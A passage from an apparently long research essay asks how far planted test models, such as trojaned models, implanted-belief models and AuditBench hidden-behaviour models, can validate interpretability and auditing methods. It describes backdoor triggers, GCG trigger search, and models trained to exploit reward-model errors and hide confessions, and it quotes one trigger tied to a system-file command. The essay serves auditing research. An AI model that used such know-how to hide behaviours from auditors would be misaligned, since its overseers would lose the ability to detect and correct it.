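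The problem is worse if a method may look for variables in any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy. One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions. In an ordinary network, linearity is an assumption, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that violate it, though it reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a variable non-linearly. In a compiled network, the researcher knows that the variables are linear because the compiler encodes them that way.

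Even when a method finds the right direction, it can describe the variable correctly in more than one way, and a fair scorer would accept all of them. If the only letters are "a", "c" and "x", then "x" and "neither a nor c" mean the same thing. A method could also report that the network averages the letters that aren't "x" and subtracts the result from 1. This swaps the meanings of 0 and 1, a difference that Méloux and colleagues ignored in their own counts.

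There is weaker reason to think the known answer is the only right one for networks trained to follow a circuit. These networks are validated by their perfect interchange intervention accuracy, but Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can have perfect accuracy on the same network. The strictness loss narrows down where the computation happens, but not what happens inside a head or an MLP. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future networks to follow a program at the level of subspaces, which would allow tests of methods that look for directions.

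### Triggers that work but were not planted

The same problem arises with planted behaviours. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS 2023 competition, the organisers fine-tuned language models to output a harmful text whenever they received a particular trigger. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made a model output a command that changes a system file.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the set-up. Each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored them in two ways. The success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received a submitted string. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings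 resembled the planted ones:

Recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ_y max_x BLEU(*x*, *y*)

*Y* is the set of planted triggers for a target, *y* is one of them, *x* is a submitted string, and BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how many words and short phrases two texts share. Each planted trigger gets the score of the submitted string most like it.

| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |
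| ARCA, an existing search method | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| UAT, an existing search method | 0.131 | 0.03 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |

Random sentences score about as well as the winners' recall of 0.167 because they happen to share some words with the planted triggers, so that score doesn't mean the winners found a sixth of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best entries only 0.027 above random sampling. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024), Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won one of the tracks, report that nobody identified the planted triggers. Yet they could make the model produce every target text with other inputs, in an average of 17 seconds per text.

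They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts from a string and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the target text more likely. When they started it from a planted trigger, it usually moved away because a small change to the trigger worked better. Only about a third of the planted triggers in the final smaller model were the best string in their neighbourhood, compared with 5.5% in an earlier version. A search for the strongest trigger was therefore unlikely to stop at a planted one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none of them singled out the planted triggers either.

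Having several triggers for each text may also have made the task harder. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting such triggers, lists this among the situations where methods for reconstructing them can struggle. Detection also has a theoretical limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient method could find.

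The winning entry's strings were all false alarms if the task was to find the triggers the organisers planted, because the organisers' list of those is complete. But nearly all of the strings did make the model output the target text, and the list is very incomplete as a list of strings that do so. Someone who wants to protect a system from attack needs to know which strings produce the text, planted or not, because an attacker can use any string that works.

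Some of the strings might also have worked on the original model, before the planting, because GCG can make ordinary chatbots begin an answer with chosen words. Entrants had that model's weights and could have checked. But the planting evidently affected more than the listed triggers. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target text went much faster if it started from the trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes finishing within three steps.

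### Which errors a researcher can count

A researcher can count what a method misses if the label is correct, but she can count its false alarms only if the label is complete. Which errors she can count therefore depends on how the model was built.

| Construction | Hits and misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program | Yes | Yes, if she accepts equivalent descriptions |
| Trained to follow a circuit | Yes | Yes for heads and MLPs, less reliably for edges |
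| Toy model trained on synthetic data | Only for features she knows the network stores | Only against the features in the data |
| Behaviour tied to a trigger | Yes, once she has measured the behaviour | Not from the label alone |
| Implanted belief | Yes, as far as her tests establish the belief | Not from the label alone |

The restriction on toy models matters because a network can create its own variables. For example, a modular-addition network contains cosines and sines that aren't in its data, so a researcher who counted every variable outside the data as a false alarm would penalise a method for finding them. She can avoid this by generating the activations directly, as in the tests of sparse autoencoders.

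For a fine-tuned model, the researcher has to check separately each finding that isn't part of the known answer. If an auditor reports that the model flatters users, she can test this on new prompts. If the model does flatter them, the finding is true, even if it has nothing to do with the planted behaviour. She can then run the same prompts on the original model to see whether the fine-tuning caused the flattery. Findings about the model's internals, such as a claim that some direction represents deception, are harder to check because she may have no independent way to test them.

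Suppose an auditor makes ten predictions and one matches the label. The other nine could also be true, so without further checks, the share of true predictions could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If she tests those nine and confirms three, the share is between 40% and 100%. She can conclude that it is 40% only if she also shows that the remaining six are false.

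## What a success shows

Suppose a method correctly reports the hidden behaviour of a planted model. The researcher would like to conclude that the method would also find hidden behaviours in models that nobody planted. For that she needs three premises:

1. The label is correct, so the model really has the behaviour.
2. The method detected the behaviour itself, and not a trace of how researchers put it there.
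3. The models she wants to audit carry their hidden behaviours in a similar form.

A method's success on a test model can mislead in three separate ways. For example, one model was trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. If the training didn't instil the belief, the label is false, and a method that reports the belief is wrong. If the model does hold the belief, the training may also have left traces of baking throughout its activations, and a method could pick those up without detecting any belief. A method that does detect the belief might work only because the belief came from one late burst of training, whereas a false belief in an ordinary model would probably have built up from scattered texts.

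Earlier sections described how researchers check labels. Traces need a different kind of check, because a method can read a trace and give the right answer every time. How much a success tells the researcher depends on a ratio:

P(success, if the method detects the behaviour) / P(success, if the method only reads traces)

Suppose a method that detects behaviours would succeed on 90% of models with planted behaviours, and a method that only detects traces of the planting would succeed on 10%. A success is then nine times as likely with the first method as with the second. If the planting leaves traces so obvious that the second method also succeeds on 90%, a success doesn't help distinguish the two methods.

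### Where each construction is weakest

| Construction | Most secure premise | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program | The label is correct | Ordinary models have a similar form |
| Trained to follow a circuit | The label is correct, at the level of heads and MLPs | Ordinary models have a similar form |
| Toy model trained on synthetic data | The method didn't read a trace, since nobody imposed an algorithm | The label is correct, if it describes the algorithm and not the data |
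| Behaviour tied to a trigger | The label is correct, once someone has measured both rates | The method didn't read a trace |
| Implanted belief | The label is correct, for plausible claims that pass several tests | The method didn't read a trace |

Compiled models have no training data to leave traces, but a method could rely on their layout instead. Tracr stores each variable in its own coordinates of the residual stream, so a method that looked at one coordinate at a time could read off a compiled model's variables and still be useless on an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues warn researchers to make sure that tools don't exploit this layout, and suggest rotating the residual stream. The rotation turns each variable into a direction across many coordinates without changing the outputs or the program. If a method succeeds before the rotation and fails after it, the method relied on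 the layout.

The difference between compiled and ordinary models is harder to remove. Lindner and colleagues point out that parts of a language model often raise or lower the probability of certain next words, and RASP can't express this. Networks trained to follow a circuit are more like ordinary ones, but their tasks are small and their circuits unusually sharp.

Toy models trained in the ordinary way develop their algorithms much as larger networks do, so a method can't mistake signs of planting for the algorithm itself. But researchers have to work out the algorithm before they can score a method against it, and the dispute over group composition showed how they can get it wrong.

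Most auditing methods are tested on fine-tuned language models, and there the main worry is traces.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether fine-tuning on a narrow topic can be detected when the model processes unrelated text. They used 33 planted models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had implanted beliefs, six were trained to give bad advice in one field, six were trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one was trained to express a love of cats.

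They ran each planted model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and took activations from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. Then they averaged the differences:

*d*ⱼ = average over texts of ( *h*ⱼ in the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ in the original )

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*. This gives five vectors per model. The researchers read them with tools that translate a vector into the words it makes the model favour. For a model with the false cake facts, the top word was "Culinary". They also added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday prompts. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started to write about a method for baking cakes.

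An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send a few prompts to both models. It then described what the fine-tuning had been for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For implanted beliefs, identifying the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
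| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method usually found the topic but much less often the details (last two columns). Finding the topic doesn't show that the method found a false belief, because a model fine-tuned on 40,000 documents of correct baking advice would presumably also produce the word "Culinary".

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. Every training text shares a theme, so the model can predict the texts slightly better by representing that theme whatever it is reading. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of each model's activation that lies along *d* with the original model's. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as expected. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. The third got slightly worse,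 but no more than when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and tasks, left few traces or none. This is the most damaging result for the argument from success, because a method could score highly on planted models by reading something that models trained in the usual way don't have. The traces of the planting are also strong enough to stand out from the effects of chat training. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared planted models with versions from before any chat training, so that the difference included both the chat training and the planting.

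The cat-loving model was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, a known way of passing a preference from one model to another. Yet the activation differences gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". No training text was about cats, so the method seems to have picked up the preference itself. This is only one model, but it shows that a readable difference isn't always just a trace of what the training data was about.

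### Planted models that recite their training text

A trace can also appear in what a model writes. Perplexity differencing looks for text that the planted model finds likely and another model doesn't. The perplexity of a text of *n* tokens is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The auditor takes thousands of short openings from ordinary text and lets the planted model continue each one. She then measures the perplexity of each continuation under both models and reads those with the largest gap. She can do this without knowing the trigger or whether one exists.

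The independent researchers who developed this method reported their results in a comment on Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note about the quality of planted models. For many publicly available planted models, the hidden behaviour appeared among the top 10 or 100 continuations, sometimes as a word-for-word training example. On AuditBench, an agent using this method detected the behaviour in 73% of cases on average, more than with any other tool tested so far, and in nearly all cases when the behaviour had been planted with documents.

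Its developers argue that a future model that deceived its users on purpose wouldn't reveal this in random continuations, so tests on models that do may mislead researchers about which tools work. A behaviour meant to stay hidden until the right prompt shouldn't appear when a model continues three words from a web page.

Arcadia Alignment counted how often this happens without any special search. Of 18,584 responses from AuditBench models based on Qwen 14B and trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in those documents, or its fictional developer. The team examined 300 of these mentions and judged 41% of them unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as established fact. For example, a model whose hidden behaviour is flattery was asked what had inspired an author to write a book, and answered that it was PRISM-4's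 personalised praise.

Multiplying these figures shows that about 3% of all responses revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted. If that rate held for each model, an auditor who read 100 responses would see the behaviour revealed at least once about 95% of the time. The main AuditBench tests used Llama models and told each one that it was PRISM-4, so the 3% rate doesn't carry over to them directly. But it shows that a method may need to do little to succeed on a model of this kind.

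### The hidden-objective auditing game

In the best-known test of auditing by people, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*).

The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the scores are mistaken. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained the model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47. It went on to exploit the other five. Nothing connects the 52 habits except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the model's exploiting the last five is good evidence that it has the objective. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to admit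 any of this.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompting and searches of the training data. Each of the three made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward-model mistakes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Marks and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and note that a real model's fault may not be explained by a small, separate part of its data.

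Sam Marks wrote in a comment on the announcement that the training data's explicit discussion of AIs with this objective was plausibly quite important for all of the researchers' auditing techniques. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts it wrote revealed information about the reward-model mistakes. Marks called this an artefact of the training and expected a rate of about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

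The documents alone didn't make the model exploit the mistakes; it did so only after the later training. So the model had learned a description of the objective separately from the objective itself, and an auditor could find the description without detecting the objective.

A replication comes close to testing this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it to exploit the mistakes, then to hide the objective. After each stage they tried two techniques from the original study. One makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other makes it continue a third-person account of the assistant's odd behaviour. Both made the model bring up reward models even after the first stage, before any training to exploit the mistakes, as we would expect if the techniques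 retrieve the description in the documents.

After the last stage, both techniques almost always failed, though in the original study they had revealed the reward-model mistakes in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The two models share an objective and most of their documents, but differ in the underlying model, the later training and some details of how the documents were presented. Success on one model didn't carry over to the other, even though the two are much more alike than a planted model and an ordinary one.

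More promisingly, the replication also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on the training documents and when the model exploited the mistakes in conversation, across quite different habits. The autoencoder had been trained on the original Llama, without any of the documents. But in the original model the same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the researchers aren't sure that an auditor who found it would have guessed the objective.

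### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

To separate a behaviour from the traces of its planting, researchers can plant it in several ways and check whether the method still works. AuditBench does this with four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with either conversations in which the assistant shows it (transcript training) or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 was found to have it (SDF). They then suppressed confessions in one of two ways. They trained some models only to imitate answers with the confession edited out. They trained the others on examples of confessions to avoid as well, with a method called KTO, and these models confessed less.

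The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time, running it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool has another language model write the beginnings of many varied plain texts, then gives them to the model without any conversation format.

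This gain came mostly from the models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder confession training and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, the agent must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool has the model continue documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this matches the format the SDF models were trained on. On the conversation-trained models with KTO, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

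Tools that look inside the model showed a similar pattern. On the SDF models with the milder confession training, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the KTO models, they lowered it by more than three points. This may be partly because the researchers had developed all their tools on 12 models with the milder confession training. They warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could create "false confidence" in tools that fail on harder targets.

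A trace of the training data can sometimes lead to a correct answer. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of them. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on the conversation-trained version with the milder confession training. The agent confirmed the behaviour by prompting, so the success is real. But the clue came from the training data, and a model that had acquired the same bias incidentally might never have produced that clue.

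Szablewski and colleagues went further in July 2026, planting behaviours in 61 models using seven methods. The three behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour expressed it at similar rates. Differences in the scores therefore couldn't come mainly from how strongly the models showed the behaviour.

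Six of the seven methods fine-tune a finished model on conversations, documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO), each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, reruns one stage of the original chat training on an altered version of that stage's data.

The researchers also made 96 more models by distillation. They had a planted model (the teacher) write conversations, then fine-tuned a clean model of a different architecture (the student) on those conversations. The student therefore learned the behaviour from the teacher's responses instead of from specially written training texts.

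They tested these models mainly with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Altered chat training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, on average | 16.3% |
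| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The spread is surprising because the models within each behaviour behave alike. It probably isn't noise, since shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the one family the researchers tested. They suggest that distilled students are harder to read because they never saw the stylistically odd text used to plant the behaviour in their teachers. If that is right, much of the 41.1% came from traces of that text.

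Distilled models are harder targets, but they may not be realistic ones. Nobody knows whether behaviours that develop by accident look more like those in distilled students or those in models fine-tuned on documents. The altered chat training imitates accidents more closely, and the low score there is a bad sign for the methods. But the experiments used models with about a billion parameters, and results might differ for larger ones.

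The best scores also generally depended on comparing the model with the planted behaviour to the one it came from. An auditor of a released model may not have the earlier version. Even a developer who has it would usually see the effects of broad training on thousands of subjects, rather than a single added behaviour.

### Whether unrelated data removes the traces

If traces come from training on one theme, diluting the theme should weaken them, and Minder and colleagues found that it did. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, their agent no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted content.

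Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, the mixed models showed a moderate tendency towards lower scores in the valid comparisons. They present their results as conflicting with those of Minder and colleagues.

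Several differences might explain this. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on implanted beliefs, while the other study also included models trained on conversations and preference pairs. Minder and colleagues also kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed and didn't match the strength of the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the lowest level of mixing, but the belief also became weaker, which may account for some of the drop in readability. Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates, which rules out that explanation for their results. However, they later discovered that much of their unrelated conversation data was duplicated, so their mixture was less varied than they had intended.

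*How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in conversations unless there is another reason to. In its medical models, the traces in the activations were already close to zero without mixing. Adding general conversations made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data, such as its bullet points.

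So researchers can't assume that a model trained on mixed data is free of traces, or that it is a harder test. They have to measure the traces in their own models, for instance by checking whether activation differences on unrelated text reveal the topic.

### Damage outside the planted behaviour

Planting can also make a model worse at other things, which is another reason to doubt that it resembles the models auditors care about. Arcadia Alignment tested AuditBench models, models trained to play characters, and models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. Most kept their scores on a test of general knowledge but followed instructions less well than the originals and chose much less consistently between possible outcomes. One AuditBench model built on Qwen, which normally reasons before it answers, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time,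 down from 100% before planting.

The replies to the note weaken this case. A developer of AuditBench said that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had produced all the core results with the Llama models. Another commenter called most of the evidence quite weak. For example, one would expect a model trained to answer in poetry to follow precise instructions less well. But this commenter thought the measure of consistent preferences might reflect something real, and agreed that planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors.

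*How to train your model organism* provides more systematic evidence that damage changes test results, though not always in the same direction. The researchers took 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*, which had been fine-tuned to give yes-or-no decisions. These models reached 86% of the original model's score on a conversation test and 47% of its score on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining each model on the same rule using DPO repaired much of the damage. In the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most, the logit lens also became better at recovering the rule.

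Here, the less damaged models were easier to read. The same was true of 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, across which general knowledge and the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76. Results for the medical models were mixed. Among those with a racial bias, the ones that kept more medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among those with a gender bias, the ones that kept more conversational ability revealed less. These are only correlations, but they mean that a researcher can't correct for damage by assuming that it made the method look better than it is.

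### What a success can still support

Lindner and colleagues treat a test on a compiled model as a minimum bar that a method should clear before anyone relies on it elsewhere. They never claimed that success would carry over to a language model. In their view, a method that passes is still worth considering, and researchers can measure its strengths in a setting where they can check every answer. The objections above don't apply to this position, but they do apply to anyone who takes a score on planted models as an estimate of how often a method would succeed on ordinary ones.

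The researcher can strengthen the inference by testing on models built in different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend. If a method finds the same behaviour in a model trained on documents, one trained on conversations and one distilled from a teacher, it's unlikely to be relying on a trace that only one of them has. The results are most useful when reported separately for each kind of model, because an average can hide a failure, as the 58.0% on AuditBench did. An average also depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark contains. If three quarters of AuditBench's models had been trained on documents, the same tool would have scored about 71%.

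Varying the construction helps only with the features that researchers think to vary, and all constructions so far share some features, such as a behaviour that someone chose in advance. Control models can rule out particular traces of the construction as explanations for a success. For example, a researcher testing a method on the hidden-objective model could also run it on a copy that was trained on the documents about reward models but not trained to exploit the reward models' mistakes. If the method reports the objective in both models, it has probably detected the effects of training on the documents.

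Some audits can make use of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned may want to know whether the stranger planted something in it. That model is itself narrowly fine-tuned, so a method that detects such traces could suit this audit. The method's successes on planted models would be fairly direct evidence that it works here, unless the stranger had hidden the traces, perhaps by distilling the behaviour into a fresh model.

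## What a failure shows

Neuroscientists have no ground truth for the brain, so they can't easily tell whether their methods work. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried popular neuroscience methods on a processor that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording booted Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and analysed the transistors as if they were neurons, counting each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse.

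| Method | What it returned | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", some of which matched real functions | Physically, there is only one type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals changed nothing, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple functions such as adding |
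| Relating each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past activity | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
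| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that followed the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Engineering students learn the chip as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out a repeating cycle of fetching an instruction and executing it. None of the methods produced anything like this description.

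This failure is hard to explain away. When a method explains a brain poorly, its defenders can blame noise, missing data or unrecorded inputs from other regions. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and knew the state of every transistor at every moment. Their system behaved identically every time, they could remove any single part, and they knew that a good explanation existed. The remaining excuses concern how they used the methods. They simulated only the start-up of three games, which probably uses a small part of what the chip can do, and they acknowledge that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation.

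The result also depends on what counted as success. The method that missed the accumulator's effect gave a wrong answer. The six patterns partly answered a smaller question, which signals matter to the chip, since the clock and the read-write signal are really there. Someone who had asked only that question might have called the result a modest success.

Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between chips and brains call for scepticism about generalising from one to the other. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, brains work far more slowly but do much more in parallel, and a small team designed the chip while evolution produced the brain. But they argue that brains also have parts that change their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that might act as clocks, so they see little reason to expect the methods to do better there. They ask why a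 method that can't explain a small, fully observed processor would explain a brain.

That argument works only if the chip is easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, gives a more precise condition: a test system must not violate the method's assumptions, but it doesn't have to work like the brain. She therefore prefers trained neural networks to a microprocessor, because their units add up weighted inputs and transform the sum, roughly as neurons do, and the networks learn their connections.

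### Five premises

A researcher who concludes from "the method missed what we planted" that "the method misses such things" relies on five premises:

1. The planted property was in the tested model.
2. It was there in a form that the method looks for.
3. The researchers ran the method properly.
4. The scorer would have recognised a right answer.
5. The tested model isn't odder than the models the researcher cares about, in a way that makes the property harder to find.

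An exact label guarantees only the first premise, so a researcher can be certain that a compiled network contains her program and still be wrong about the other four.

A failure can reveal a real weakness in the method even if the second premise is false. Suppose a method looks for a separate direction for each value of a variable, but the network stores the variable as a single number, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network seems to. The method will fail because of how the variable is stored. If ordinary networks often store variables this way too, the method will fail on them for the same reason. The failure can be discounted only if this way of storing variables is unique to the test model.

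AuditBench shows how easily the third premise can fail. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the AI agent using them. One tool lets the agent write the beginning of a text for the model to continue, but the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A version that generates many beginnings automatically reliably exposed certain behaviours in models trained on documents. With the simple version, the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the models' tendency to reveal them was the same.

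In other runs the agent had the evidence and misread it. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The agent received summaries that described this directly from Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts a model through prepared conversations, but it mistook the behavior for sycophancy. In a model that hardcodes the answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

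A low score in such runs measures the tool and the agent together, so it doesn't show that the tool itself misses the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also tested tools without the agent. They told another language model the true behaviour and asked whether each tool output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour, so a tool that also fails this test has probably found little.

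The fourth premise is that the scorer is accurate. In AuditBench, a language model judges whether any of the agent's ten predictions matches the label. If it wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, a perfect method would score 90%. On a compiled network, a scorer that accepts only the compiler's wording would wrongly reject equivalent descriptions. Both errors would look like failures of the method.

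### When the test model is odd

The objection to Jonas and Kording's chip also applies to compiled transformers, and Gupta and colleagues have raised it because the weights are so unnatural. A compiled transformer resembles its target more than a chip resembles a brain, since it is built from attention heads and MLPs, as an ordinary language model is. But someone designed how those parts are arranged, as with the chip, and a method can fail because of that design.

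A compiled head might copy one letter from elsewhere in the string. The compiler multiplies the head's scores by 100, so the weight on the chosen position differs from 1 by only about *e*⁻⁵⁰. Lowering that position's score from 1 to 0.99 changes its weight by less than 10⁻²¹. A method that estimates a connection's importance from gradients, as edge attribution patching does, would therefore give the connection that carries the score almost no importance. But replacing what the connection carries with its value on another input may make the head copy the wrong letter.

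The method has missed an essential connection, and the label is certainly correct. The cause is the factor of 100 that the compiler uses to make its heads almost exact. With a factor of 5, the gradient would be large enough to notice, but the head would also put about 7% of its weight on the beginning token. So the same design choice makes the label exact and the method fail. Ordinary heads need not be this sharp, though some may be.

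Anyone can dismiss a failure by calling the test model odd, so a critic should name the odd feature and predict what happens without it. In this example, the researcher can recompile the program with a smaller factor and check whether the method finds the connection. She can also run the method on a network trained to follow the same circuit. If the method still fails, she has less reason to blame the compiler.

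Lindsay worries instead that researchers tend to choose test cases with simple answers they can already describe, and that methods developed on such cases may find only simple answers. She thinks it is an advantage that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm in advance, because a researcher who already knows the answer can reach it even when the method didn't lead there. She would judge a method by whether further experiments confirm the explanations it suggests.

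Her approach avoids any doubt about a label, but it can't replace planted models as a test of failure. An experiment can expose a wrong explanation that a method suggests, but if the method overlooks something, nobody knows there is anything to test.

### How doubt about the label weakens a failure

The first premise is often uncertain for fine-tuned models, and this affects failures and successes differently. Let *r* be the chance that the planted property is really in the model. Suppose a working method reports the property 90% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, while a broken method reports it 10% of the time in either case.

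The working method then reports the property with probability 0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), which is 0.1 + 0.8*r*, and fails to report it with probability 0.9 − 0.8*r*. The broken method fails to report it with probability 0.9. If the researcher initially thinks that the method is as likely to work as not, Bayes' rule gives:

P(works, after a failure) = (0.9 − 0.8*r*) / (1.8 − 0.8*r*)

P(works, after a success) = (0.1 + 0.8*r*) / (0.2 + 0.8*r*)

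| Chance that the property is present (*r*) | Chance that the method works, after a failure | Chance that the method works, after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

Doubt about the label weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success. A working method rarely misses a property that is present, so even a small chance that the property is absent accounts for many of the apparent misses. At *r* = 0.9, the working method fails to report the property 18% of the time. Half of this comes from real misses (0.9 × 0.1) and half from models where there was nothing to report (0.1 × 0.9). The 10% doubt therefore nearly doubles the method's apparent failure rate, from 10% to 18%, while its apparent success rate falls only from 90% to 82%, still far above the broken method's 10%.

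The exact figures depend on the rates I assumed for illustration, but the asymmetry doesn't.

It holds whenever a working method reports a property more often when the property is present than when it is absent. If we measure a result's strength by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so that the strengths of independent results add, then a success keeps at least the fraction *r* of its full strength and a failure keeps at most that fraction. At *r* = 0.6, with the rates above, a success keeps about 80% of its strength and a failure about 35%.

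Repeating the test helps only if the labels can be wrong independently. Suppose the method misses the property in five planted models, each with *r* = 0.9. If the labels could be wrong independently, the chance that the method works falls to about 0.03%. But if all five models come from one recipe that either worked every time or never worked, the chance falls only to about 9%, and further failures on models from that recipe can't lower it. This could happen with implanted beliefs, because an implausible claim may not take hold in any of the models.

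### Limited-parameter fine-tuning and its screen

Using these formulas requires an estimate of *r*. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a basis for estimating it for some of the AuditBench models. The paper tests a new auditing method that checks whether a model has a suspected behaviour without the auditor needing to know what triggers it.

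1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. She fine-tunes the model on them but updates only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%.
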